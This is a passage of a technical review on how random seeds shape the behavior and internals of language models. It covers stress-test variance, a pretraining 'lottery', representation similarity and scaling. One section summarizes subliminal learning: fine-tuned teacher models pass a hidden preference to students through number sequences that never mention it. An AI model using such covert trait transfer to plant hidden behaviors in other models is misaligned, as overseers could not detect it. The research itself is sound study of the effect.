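The pretraining seed affected results on every stress test, and the effect persisted after fine-tuning. But the seed can account for a large share of the variance even when the models differ little. On MNLI pairs from other genres, its share is 49%, yet all 100 models scored within a point of one another. The shares are imprecise because they are estimated from five pretraining seeds. For HANS, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 67%.

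MNLI accuracy predicted most stress test scores poorly, so choosing the model with the highest MNLI accuracy would not reliably yield the most robust one. Scores on different stress tests were also only weakly correlated, except where two tests measured much the same thing. A model that handles negation well may still fail on numbers, so it would be misleading to call some of these models robust in general and others fragile.

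### Pretraining seed or fine-tuning seed?

Comparing individual answers gives a more direct estimate of how much the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds each affect behavior. Sellam and colleagues did this with the 25 MultiBERTs, fine-tuning each run five times. On ordinary MNLI pairs, two models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds gave the same answer 93.6% of the time. If their pretraining seeds also differed, agreement fell to 90.1%. On the HANS counterexamples, agreement was 88.3% with the same pretraining seed and 81.9% with different ones.

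In percentage points, the pretraining seed matters almost twice as much on the counterexamples, where it lowers agreement by 6.4 points instead of 3.5. But the fine-tuning seed matters more there too. To separate the two, let p be the probability that a fine-tuned copy of a given run answers "entailment" on a given pair. Two copies of that run disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For copies of two different runs, the probability is 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p over all runs. The second figure exceeds the average of the first by exactly twice the variance of p across runs. The share of disagreement that comes from the pretraining seed is therefore

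share = 1 − (disagreement with the same pretraining seed) / (disagreement with different pretraining seeds)

The same reasoning works for MNLI's three labels. The formula puts the pretraining seed's share of the disagreement at 35% on both MNLI (1 − 6.4/9.9) and the HANS counterexamples (1 − 11.7/18.1), even though the disagreement from both sources is nearly twice as high on the counterexamples.

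In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) provide the same comparison for ordinary MNLI pairs at five model sizes. They pretrained ten BERT models at each size and fine-tuned each one five times.

| Models | Test | Disagreement, same pretraining seed | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds | Share from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (Base size) | MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 35% |
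| MultiBERTs (Base size) | HANS counterexamples | 11.7% | 18.1% | 35% |
| BERT-Mini, 4 layers | MNLI | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| BERT-Small, 4 wider layers | MNLI | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| BERT-Medium, 8 layers | MNLI | 8.0% | 10.7% | 25% |
| BERT-Base, 12 layers | MNLI | 8.5% | 10.6% | 20% |
| BERT-Large, 24 layers | MNLI | 8.6% | 10.1% | 15% |

Fine-tuning causes most of the disagreement in these models, and its share grows with model size. Total disagreement hardly changes with size, so the larger models were not much more alike after fine-tuning. The exact split depends on the training recipe, and the two estimates of pretraining's share for BERT-Base are 20% and 35%. The recipes differed in several ways. For example, Zhong and colleagues pretrained on shorter sequences than Sellam and colleagues did.

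Accuracy on the HANS counterexamples varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Some of this range must come from fine-tuning, because each seed's accuracy is an average of only five fine-tuned models. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, fine-tuning alone produced a standard deviation of at most about 6 points across all the counterexamples (the average of the standard deviations for the three shortcuts). If the MultiBERTs vary as much from fine-tuning, averages of five models would have a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points, and the highest and lowest of 25 such averages would be up to 11 points apart even if the pretraining seed had no effect. The agreement rates are therefore better evidence for the effect of pretraining than the range is. They support the conjecture that repeating the pretraining adds variation, but in BERT it adds less than fine-tuning already produces.

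### Could the spread be noise from small or artificial tests?

A skeptic might attribute these differences to the tests. Much of the seed spread on ordinary benchmarks comes from having too few questions, and HANS is an artificial test designed to make models fail.

Test size cannot explain how much the runs' scores vary on HANS. If every answer were an independent coin flip, scores on a test of about nine pairs would have a standard deviation of 17 points, the same as on the swapped sentences, but HANS has far more than nine pairs.

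Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, identify the actual source of the spread. They split the variance of a model's accuracy across seeds into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [sum of the variances of single items + sum of the covariances between different items]

The first part is the independent noise behind the earlier formula for seed spread. The second part, the covariance, is large when many items change from right to wrong together. Suppose half of all runs get each of 1,000 items right. If the items vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is 1.6 points. If they all change together, each run scores either 0% or 100%, and the standard deviation is 50 points. Zhou and colleagues estimated both parts from repeated fine-tuning and found that covariance contributed far more to the instability.

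They also compared many tests after adjusting for size. In the table, a value of 1 means a test is as stable across fine-tuning seeds as ordinary MNLI pairs, and 10 means its size-adjusted standard deviation is ten times as large.

| Test | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard (difficult items from an ordinary test) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| EQUATE, pairs from real sources | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
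| EQUATE, synthetic pairs | 13.2 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| HANS | 11.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | 13.7 | 21.9 | 27.4 |

Artificial tests can exaggerate how differently runs behave. On EQUATE, which tests reasoning about quantities, scores on real-world pairs were about as stable as on MNLI, while scores on synthetic pairs were 13 to 22 times less stable. Synthetic tests, like the grammar test BLiMP, often repeat one construction, so a run can fail a whole block of items at once. The difference between runs is real and would appear again on another thousand sentences of the same kind, but it may be a difference in only one rule that the test checks a thousand times. A 66-point range on swapped subjects and objects doesn't mean that two runs would give different answers to 66% of the unfamiliar questions that users ask.

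Two models may also differ partly because one happened to stop training at a good checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on numerical reasoning could change dramatically between neighboring checkpoints of a single fine-tuning run.

Independent evidence suggests that the HANS scores reflect different rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work that found two groups among the 100 models from McCoy and colleagues. One group used grammar with some success on the word-overlap counterexamples, and the other treated sentences almost as unordered collections of words. The two groups also occupied separate basins of the loss landscape (regions of low loss separated by higher loss). If the scores differed only because of noise on individual items, they should not correlate with the models' positions in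 the landscape.

Further evidence comes from image classifiers, for which the whole training process was repeated from random weights. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* estimates how much runs truly differ by subtracting the independent noise on single items from the total variance, which leaves the part due to covariance. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photos, the remaining standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photos and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The true differences between runs were thus more than seven times larger on the unfamiliar inputs, but still small. The best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by just over a point on sketches. The paper does not explain why unfamiliar inputs have this effect.

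### A lottery among 278 runs

Most of the disagreement between BERT runs comes from the fine-tuning seed, but Yang and Park found the opposite in a small artificial world (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, 2026). They pretrained the same six-layer transformer 278 times, changing only the initial weights and the data order. Judging by its dimensions, the network has about 1.6 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than BERT-Large.

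The artificial world consists of 5,175 cities with real coordinates. The training text describes geometric relations between them, such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, where each code stands for a city. The text never gives the coordinates, so a model has to infer the map from distances, angles and other relations.

Yang and Park fine-tuned each model on the new task of calculating the signed angle between two line segments that connect four cities. During fine-tuning, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The unfamiliar test inputs combined cities from both regions. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

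The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, and the median model answered 89% of new questions of the familiar kind correctly. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, a 7.2-fold difference. This ratio overstates the difference because the lowest scores are close to chance (6%). Yang and Park count a model as generalizing only if it scores above 20.5%, slightly more than the best result of models that had never seen the two regions together in pretraining. By this standard, 216 of the 278 models failed, 47 passed with scores below 30%, and 15 scored at least 30%.

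Models with lower pretraining loss tended to generalize better, but the correlation was only −0.41, so loss explained about 17% of the variance. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were in the top group of 15, about as many as random selection would give.

Yang and Park also checked whether the remaining differences in loss could explain the result. For 266 of the seeds, they went back to the checkpoint where the loss first reached 0.960, give or take 0.005, and fine-tuned from there. Accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 8% to 45%. These scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints, so the ranking of the seeds was largely settled by the earlier checkpoint.

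Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each to compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy on mixed questions. It accounted for 90% in a smaller experiment, but that figure is inflated because they had chosen the seven models to include both very good and very bad ones.

These shares are much higher than BERT's, possibly because the tasks differ. MNLI examples leave open whether a model should rely on word overlap or grammar, so fine-tuning can push the same pretrained model toward either. The city task requires a map that connects the two regions, and fine-tuning examples that stay within one region do little to build it. A model that finished pretraining without a usable map would then fail under almost any fine-tuning seed.

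A good outcome depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, not on either alone. Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten seeds with the data orders of the same ten seeds and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12), or how well its data order did with other initial weights (r = 0.02). The best new combination scored 36%, although the two seeds it came from had scored 30% and 25%. A developer therefore could not reuse the initial weights from a good run with reshuffled data and expect another good result.

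### The proposed cause

Yang and Park attribute the differences to each model's internal representations of the cities, the patterns of numbers it computes for each one. In a good model, these patterns form something like a single map, while in a poor one the map is distorted or its regions don't fit together.

For their first test, they ran a separate version of the experiment in which they added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal signals throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates so that each city had a fixed but wrong location, accuracy stayed at 17%. The benefit therefore came from the correct geometry rather than just from giving each city a distinct label.

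They then tried to transfer the ability from a good model to two poor ones. In one version, they trained each poor model to match the good model's internal signals in the fifth layer, first on ordinary pretraining text and then during fine-tuning. In the other, they trained each poor model to match the good model's predictions on the same pretraining text.

| Training of the poor model | Model A, mixed questions (%) | Model B, mixed questions (%) |
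|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Matching the good model's predictions | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Matching the good model's internal signals | 28.0 | 27.1 |

Before matching, each poor model's top prediction agreed with the good model's on 81% of tokens, and the KL divergences were only 0.06 and 0.10. Matching the predictions reduced the divergence to between 0.02 and 0.03 but didn't improve generalization. Two models can therefore make very similar predictions on ordinary text and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. Even if large models trained from different seeds had a small KL divergence, they might still generalize differently.

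Fine-tuning can hide a poor map because it lets the model change its representation to fit the training examples. When Yang and Park penalized such changes, many models could no longer learn even the familiar questions, and accuracy on these ranged from 10% to 86% across models. The correlation between accuracy on familiar questions and performance on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

The explanation is still incomplete, because matching internal signals raised the poor models only to about 28%, far below the 90% that the correct coordinates made possible. Yang and Park also could not identify which property of a representation makes it good. Simple geometric summaries had almost no correlation with the outcome. The best predictor was how well a linear probe could read the answer to the new task from the pretrained model, but the top tenth of models by this measure included only seven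 of the 15 best.

### Does the lottery carry over to larger models?

Yang and Park repeated part of the study on the ten Pythia seeds at 160 million parameters and the ten at 410 million. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on statements of which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included questions about which country the person lives in. They then tested the models on the same question for the other 160 people. To answer it, a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

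Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones. If the test has one question for each of the 160 people, independent noise could produce a gap of up to about 11 points between the best and worst of ten equally good models. Noise could therefore explain the entire gap among the smaller models and up to about 12 of the 24 points among the larger ones. The ten larger models also include seeds 3 and 4, whose pretraining went visibly wrong, and each seed had only one fine-tuning run in this comparison.

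The transfer experiment is stronger evidence. Fine-tuning the weakest 160-million-parameter model to match a better seed's internal signals near the top of the network raised it from 22% to 40%. A control that kept the model close to its own original signals reached only 26%. Each figure is an average of four fine-tuning runs, and every treated run beat every control run. At 410 million parameters, the same method raised one weak model from 28% to 47–56%, depending on the settings. Yang and Park chose these settings after an earlier attempt with shallower layers and stronger matching showed no benefit.

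However, one of the two 410-million-parameter models used as a source of better signals had scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park chose it because it scored well when they limited changes to its representation. A low score after ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't always mean that pretraining produced a poor representation, and the 24-point range is an unreliable measure of how much the pretrained models differ.

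The experiments support the claim that representations from different seeds can differ in ways that affect generalization, at least up to 410 million parameters. They don't show that large models vary as much as the 278 small ones. The small models learned about a single set of cities from seven kinds of statement, and most failed the test. Web text describes the same facts in many ways, which could rule out more of the poor solutions. McCoy and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for HANS, training on data that cover more kinds of sentence.

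The same instability may also appear at 3 billion parameters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the bracket warm-up reliably improved the ten-test average, but its effect on BLiMP ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9 across the three seeds. BLiMP's sentences are mostly plain English, so they are more familiar than those in a true stress test. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether their lottery exists in larger-scale pretraining. Finding out would take many pretraining seeds at a large size, several fine-tuning runs for each, and a test with varied questions.

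## Do the runs work the same way inside?

Runs from different seeds start to encode much the same information at about the same point in training. However, they often use different parts of the network for the same task, and their internal values are in unrelated coordinates.

Behavioral tests can miss such differences. Suppose one run has learned to multiply and another has memorized the products of all two-digit numbers. Both would pass any test on two-digit numbers, but only the first would work on three-digit numbers. The models in Yang and Park's fine-tuning lottery are a real example, since runs with similar predictions on their pretraining text later generalized very differently.

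### Why researchers cannot simply compare weights

Different weights can produce exactly the same behavior. A network with two hidden units that computes 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x) gives the same output if the units trade places, although this reorders its weights. A layer of 256 units can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways. Doubling the weight into a unit of this type and halving the weight out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

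Two transformers can also behave identically while the numbers in their residual streams differ. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Suppose it contains (3, 4) and a later unit reads it with weights (1, 0), which gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and the result is still 3. If everything that reads or writes the stream rotates in the same way, the transformer's behavior stays the same. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists these symmetries for a small transformer. Rotation preserves that transformer's behavior only after the scaling factors of its normalization layers have been moved into the neighboring weights.

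Researchers therefore compare properties that such changes don't affect, like what information a simple classifier can read from a network, or what happens to the output when they disable part of the network.

### Do the runs encode the same information?

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the PolyPythias runs with probes, which are small linear classifiers. A probe receives a network's internal signals for a token and predicts a label for it, such as "noun". The seven tasks covered parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, classes of word meaning, names, coreference, sentiment and topic.

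A probe can sometimes learn the labels even from the random signals of an untrained network, so Van der Wal and colleagues measured codelength as well as accuracy. Codelength is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, counting the probe's complexity. The code is shorter when the network represents the information more directly.

Both measures changed similarly across seeds during training. They began to improve around step 1,000 and were close to their final values by step 10,000. The curves also had nearly the same shape at different model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.98 for codelength. Correlations this high are easier to get than they may seem, because all the curves start low and rise at the same time.

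Van der Wal and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that representations remain similar across seeds. Each probe could combine the layers in whatever proportions worked best, so two runs could hold the same information in different layers and still get the same result. The study also measured the angle between probes, but only for successive checkpoints of the same run, where it fell to about 20° late in training. This shows that each run's representation stabilizes, but not that different runs reach the same one. Probes also can't show whether a network uses the information they detect.

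### The same task in different heads

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving some tokens more weight than others. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help models interpret ambiguous words. In "She liked the marinated lamb", the adjective shows that the lamb is food, while "friendly" would make it an animal. They measured how much weight each head gave to the adjective when the model processed "lamb". They also measured how well a model's representations of an ambiguous word in different sentences predicted people's ratings of how related its meanings were.

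Disabling two heads in layer 3 of the main 14-million-parameter Pythia model made the model's representations match the human ratings less well. Disabling two other heads in the same layer did less damage.

Rivière and Trott then examined nine other seeds at all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, attention to the adjective changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the match with human ratings changed sharply at similar steps. But the head that gave the adjective the most weight was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Heads within a layer can be reordered without changing the model's behavior, so their numbering is arbitrary. But each layer works on the output of those before it, so the difference in layer is a real difference between the runs.

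The heads' function is less certain. The adjective always came directly before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token would also have scored well. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the main model's two heads attended mostly to "of". They disabled heads only in the main models, so it is unknown whether the corresponding heads in the nine seeds have the same effect on the output.

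*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) compared four seeds of a much smaller transformer, with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the data order. Earlier work had identified the heads in each run's induction circuit. In this circuit, previous-token heads in the first layer help induction heads in the second layer copy repeated sequences.

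| Seed | Previous-token heads (layer 0) | Current-token head (layer 0) | Induction heads (layer 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

The heads' index numbers are again arbitrary, but the runs also differ in how many heads they use, which is a real difference. Two runs split each main step of the circuit between two heads, and the other two use one head per step. The layers match in all four runs, but this is weak evidence that the runs work the same way, because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer and a two-layer model has only one way to arrange that.

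To compare whole networks, Wang and colleagues calculated a "susceptibility" for each head and each token in its context. They randomly varied the weights of one head, favoring variations that did little harm to the overall loss. A head normally supports the prediction of a particular token if the variations that hurt the model overall also made it worse at predicting that token, and normally suppresses the prediction if they made the model better at it. Each token gets 16 numbers, one per head, and the program UMAP maps the tokens so that those with similar numbers lie close together.

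All four seeds produced similar long, thin maps, with word endings along one side, repeated sequences along the other, and a fin made up of spaces that follow other spaces. These spaces separated from the main body during training in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4.

The resemblance between the maps is a visual judgment, and UMAP can distort distances. In seed 1, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation, running from tokens that most heads support to tokens that most heads suppress. The maps may therefore look alike partly because of this simple property of the tokens, rather than because the runs share a detailed organization.

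### Are the seeds rotations of one another?

McCann makes the strongest claim of similarity, that separately trained transformers compute the same function and differ mainly by a rotation of the residual stream. The main test used nine Pythia models trained from different seeds, each with 70 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 numbers per token.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the signals from seed 1, then used it to rebuild the signals from the other seeds. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each signal from a few "features" in a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction in the stream. The score is the explained variance, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always outputting the average signal.

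Without any adjustment, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. McCann then ran both seeds on the same text and searched for the rotation that best aligned their signals:

R = the rotation O that minimizes ‖A₂O − A₁‖

Here A₁ and A₂ are tables with one row of 512 numbers per token. After this rotation, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give 32.00.

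The PolyPythias runs have a kappa of only about 0.5, whereas seeds that were exact rotations of one another would give identical answers. The rotation can therefore explain only part of the relationship, and the reconstruction scores probably overstate that part. As a control, McCann tested random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real signals in a small transformer trained on bracket sequences. The autoencoder rebuilt this noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as for rotated signals from another seed (0.98 to 0.99). A rotation that only lined up the directions of greatest variation could thus score well without matching any individual features.

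A stricter test is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in both seeds. For the 70-million-parameter models, the average correlation rose from close to zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, which shows a real correspondence. But only 15% to 51% of features, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5, so in most layers at least half of the features have no close match.

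McCann also trained separate autoencoders on different seeds, and the result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Most of their dictionary entries matched without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. The best matches between two unrelated dictionaries of this size should be below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started with the same random dictionary and changed it little, in which case the match would not be evidence about the language models.

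The rotation has also not passed a causal test. McCann took directions that shift seed 1's output, for example toward positive sentiment, and added them to other seeds without rotating them. This disturbed the other seeds' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as seed 1's. Researchers still need to rotate the directions first and check whether they then have the intended effect.

The bracket transformers provide clearer evidence that runs can behave alike but work differently. McCann trained five of them with the same input and output weights and aligned the other four with the first as closely as possible. Their outputs were nearly identical, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0002. McCann then disabled ten components one at a time and measured the effect on the loss. The effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between runs. Imperfect alignment may account for some of this difference, but corresponding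 components were not equally important in each run.

### Does the initialization leave a permanent trace?

Even before training, the seed affects which tokens a network ranks first. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded which next token ranked first. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased network would rank each token first about 0.002% of the time. A GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters ranked one token first for 6.35% of the long sequences when initialized with seed 42, and a different token first for 10.20% with seed 43. A token can rank first by a tiny margin, so the probabilities can still be nearly uniform. The effect was much weaker in a small Llama-style network, where the token that ranked first most often did so less than 0.1% of the time.

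The cause is the asymmetry of common activation functions, which pass positive values but block or shrink negative ones. Their outputs therefore lean positive for every input, which gives the signals for unrelated texts a component in common. The random weights determine the direction of this component and hence which tokens it favors. For a simplified layer, Li and colleagues prove that two unrelated inputs come out with an expected cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. Attention then averages over the T tokens in a sequence, which cancels many of the differences but keeps the common part. This raises the similarity to

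T / (T + π − 1)

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens.

Li and colleagues report that these biases persist throughout training. Their method, SeedPrint, uses them to tell apart models that differ only in their initial weights, even after extensive training. This is consistent with the faint traces of the initial weights that Suzuki and colleagues found in generated text. But a trace can identify a run without affecting its behavior much.

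### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, shared initial weights do affect behavior. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original finding by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model that favored a certain animal generated data that never mentioned it, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on these data came to favor the same animal. Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models with independent initializations.

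Their theoretical explanation also relies on shared initial weights. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student both start with weights w, and that fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any given text, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

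d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which cannot be negative. Training on number lists therefore tends to pull the student's weights toward the teacher's, along with whatever else the change d affects. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and nothing guarantees a positive overlap.

Tang and colleagues tested which parts of a shared history matter. They fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences like "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal. The teachers then generated number sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. A student counted as a success if it gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. If the teacher's preference had no effect, the success rate would rarely exceed about 6%.

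| Models | What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median gain among successes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia 160M | initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia 160M | data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia 160M | neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| DataDecide 1B | everything (same pretrained model) | 86% | 9.6 |
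| DataDecide 1B | initial weights, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| DataDecide 1B | corpus, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| DataDecide 1B | neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Shared initial weights are therefore not necessary for subliminal learning. Even between Pythia and DataDecide models, which have different architectures, 14% of students acquired the teacher's preference. But in the Pythia models, sharing the initial weights helped far more than sharing the data order. In the DataDecide models, sharing the initial weights made no visible difference, but the models that shared them had trained on different corpora. These results don't show how much the initial weights matter at 1 billion parameters when the corpus is the same.

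### Initialization or data order?

Tang and colleagues had to retrain some of the models to separate the two causes, because they discovered an error in PolyPythias. Three of the 160-million-parameter runs were supposed to differ from the original Pythia model only in their initial weights. Their weights were different at step 0 but identical to the original's by step 1. Tang and colleagues found evidence that the weights had been reset while the optimizer kept a record of the first gradient, computed from the discarded weights. The three runs therefore have the same initial weights and data order as the original, so they cannot show the effect of initialization, either here or in *Copying Before Suppression*, which includes runs from this set.

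By the end of training, these three runs were as far from the original in weight space as runs with a different data order. Transfer between them and the original was also much weaker than between copies of the same model. Apparently, a single stray gradient and small numerical differences were enough to separate the runs.

Tang and colleagues also reran the original recipe with the same seeds and software version, but on eight chips instead of 32, which changed the rounding errors. Transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights but different data orders. By this measure, a new data order had no more effect than the accumulated rounding differences, although this comparison is based on a single rerun.

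This suggests that shared initial weights keep runs similar, while a different data order is just one of many disturbances that can make them diverge. McCann found that the coordinates in one layer of a Pythia run rotated only about half as far between step 3,000 and the end of training as the distance between two seeds. Part of a run's early coordinate system may therefore survive, and runs that start with the same weights could keep some of it in common, which may help explain their similarity. But for generated text, Suzuki and colleagues found that data order left the stronger trace. Which cause matters more seems to depend on which kind of difference researchers measure.

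### What subliminal learning measures

Strong transfer does not always mean two models are alike inside, because part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that kept the same number frequencies but removed all other patterns. These synthetic sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in DataDecide models.

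Tang and colleagues also found that swapping the teacher and student could greatly change the strength of transfer, whereas a measure of similarity should be the same in both directions. To study how this asymmetry developed during pretraining, they paired teachers and students from different checkpoints. In most 160-million-parameter runs, transfer was weak at first and then increased sharply, at a time that varied from run to run. The abilities to pass on a preference and to pick one up developed separately. For example, Pythia's checkpoint at step 85,000 was a better teacher than student.

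Copies of the same model had no consistent advantage when students received more information. In a second set of experiments, the students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token. The preference passed between models whether or not they shared initial weights or data order.

Some of this transfer can happen directly through the animal's name, since the teacher's probabilities include those for the name. Tang and colleagues tested this by removing animal names from a training signal that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. This sharply reduced transfer between copies of the same 160-million-parameter model but did not eliminate it. Almost no transfer remained from a 160-million to a 410-million-parameter model. The part of the signal not carried by animal names therefore seems to depend more on shared internals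 than the part carried by the names. The evidence comes from small models and harmless preferences, mostly for animals. In the number experiments, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came with some loss of general language ability.

### Which internal similarities predict similar behavior?

The easiest similarities to find predict individual answers poorly. Probes showed the same information developing on the same schedule in runs whose answers agreed with a kappa of only about 0.5. A head's location is also a poor guide, because the 14-million-parameter seeds improved at the same time whether the head was in layer 3 or layer 4. Among McCann's bracket transformers, the pair with the most similar outputs had the lowest correlation between the effects of disabling their components. With only four pairs, that pattern could be chance, but the pair still shows that outputs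 can agree closely without close agreement in mechanism.

Internal similarity is more informative when it concerns the representation a task needs. In Yang and Park's transfer experiments, matching a good model's internal signals helped poor models generalize, but matching its predictions did not. Shared initial weights also help predict how models respond to further training, at least for Pythia students that learn from number sequences, but separately seeded runs do not share initial weights.

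None of these studies measured both internal similarity and per-item agreement for many pairs of runs trained on ordinary text. Until someone does, a high similarity score between two networks is weak evidence that they will respond alike to a new input.

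## Does convergence grow with model size and data?

Larger models and more data generally bring the predictions of runs with different seeds closer together on ordinary text. For abilities that a run either acquires or lacks, however, runs can become less alike as model size increases before they become more alike. The smallest models all fail and the largest mostly succeed, but at the sizes in between, the outcome depends on the seed.

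### Why better predictions should be more similar

A language model's average loss has two parts:

average loss = entropy of the text + KL(true distribution‖model)

The entropy is the unpredictability that no model can remove. The KL divergence is the extra loss from the model's errors, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Two runs that both reached zero would therefore have the same probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues start from this argument in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*.

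No real run gets that far, and the example of butter and jam showed that two runs can improve while growing apart. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove a result that also covers imperfect models. They start with models that predict a number, and they define the disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. Suppose the true value is 10 and the models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, but their midpoint, 10.5, has a squared error of only 0.25. In general,

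D = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of the midpoint)

which here gives 2 × (4 + 9 − 0.5) = 25, the square of the gap between 8 and 13. The more two models disagree, the more it helps to average them.

Now take two networks of size n. A network of size 2n can contain both and output their midpoint, so the midpoint cannot beat the best network of size 2n. Let R(n) be the lowest error that any network of size n can reach, and suppose both networks come within ε of it. Then

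D ≤ 4 × [R(n) − R(2n) + ε]

If doubling a network's size would barely reduce its error, two nearly optimal networks of the original size must make nearly the same predictions, even if both are often wrong.

A similar bound for language models applies to the geometric spread, which is how far the loss of two pooled runs falls below the average of their separate losses. A network twice the size could run both models and pool their predictions, so the spread is at most R(n) − R(2n) + ε, where R is now the loss per token.

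The bound can shrink very slowly as networks grow. Eaton and colleagues cite scaling studies in which the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to n^(−γ), with γ typically between 0.05 and 0.5. If ε is negligible, the bound falls at the same rate. Halving the bound then requires a network 4 times as large if γ is 0.5, but about a million times as large if γ is 0.05.

### Why size alone is not enough

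In practice ε may not be negligible, because training on limited text can leave a network far from the best predictions it could make. *Pre-training under infinite compute* provides evidence that this causes runs to keep making different predictions even at very large sizes. The study trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and extrapolated their loss to infinite size. The extrapolated loss was 3.43 nats per token for a single model and 3.17 for an ensemble of infinitely many such models trained from different seeds.

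If infinitely large runs all made the same predictions, pooling them would gain nothing. The pool averages the models' log-probabilities, as the geometric spread requires, so the gain estimates the spread. The pooled models were trained with twice as many passes over the data as the best single models and half the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Their own average loss should therefore be no lower than 3.43, which implies a spread of at least 0.26 nats per token. This estimate is a long extrapolation from four model sizes and pools of at most five runs.

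Earlier theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li offers a possible reason for the gap. If several features of the data each give mostly correct predictions, a single run tends to learn only some of them, and different runs learn different ones.

More text should narrow the gap between single models and pools. The study repeated its analysis with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to infinite data, where the loss limits for single models and pools were close, between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. The loss above these limits fell as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24. If single models and pools share the same limit and exponent, the gap halves each time the amount of text grows about 18- to 20-fold.

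### Small differences in loss can hide large differences in behavior

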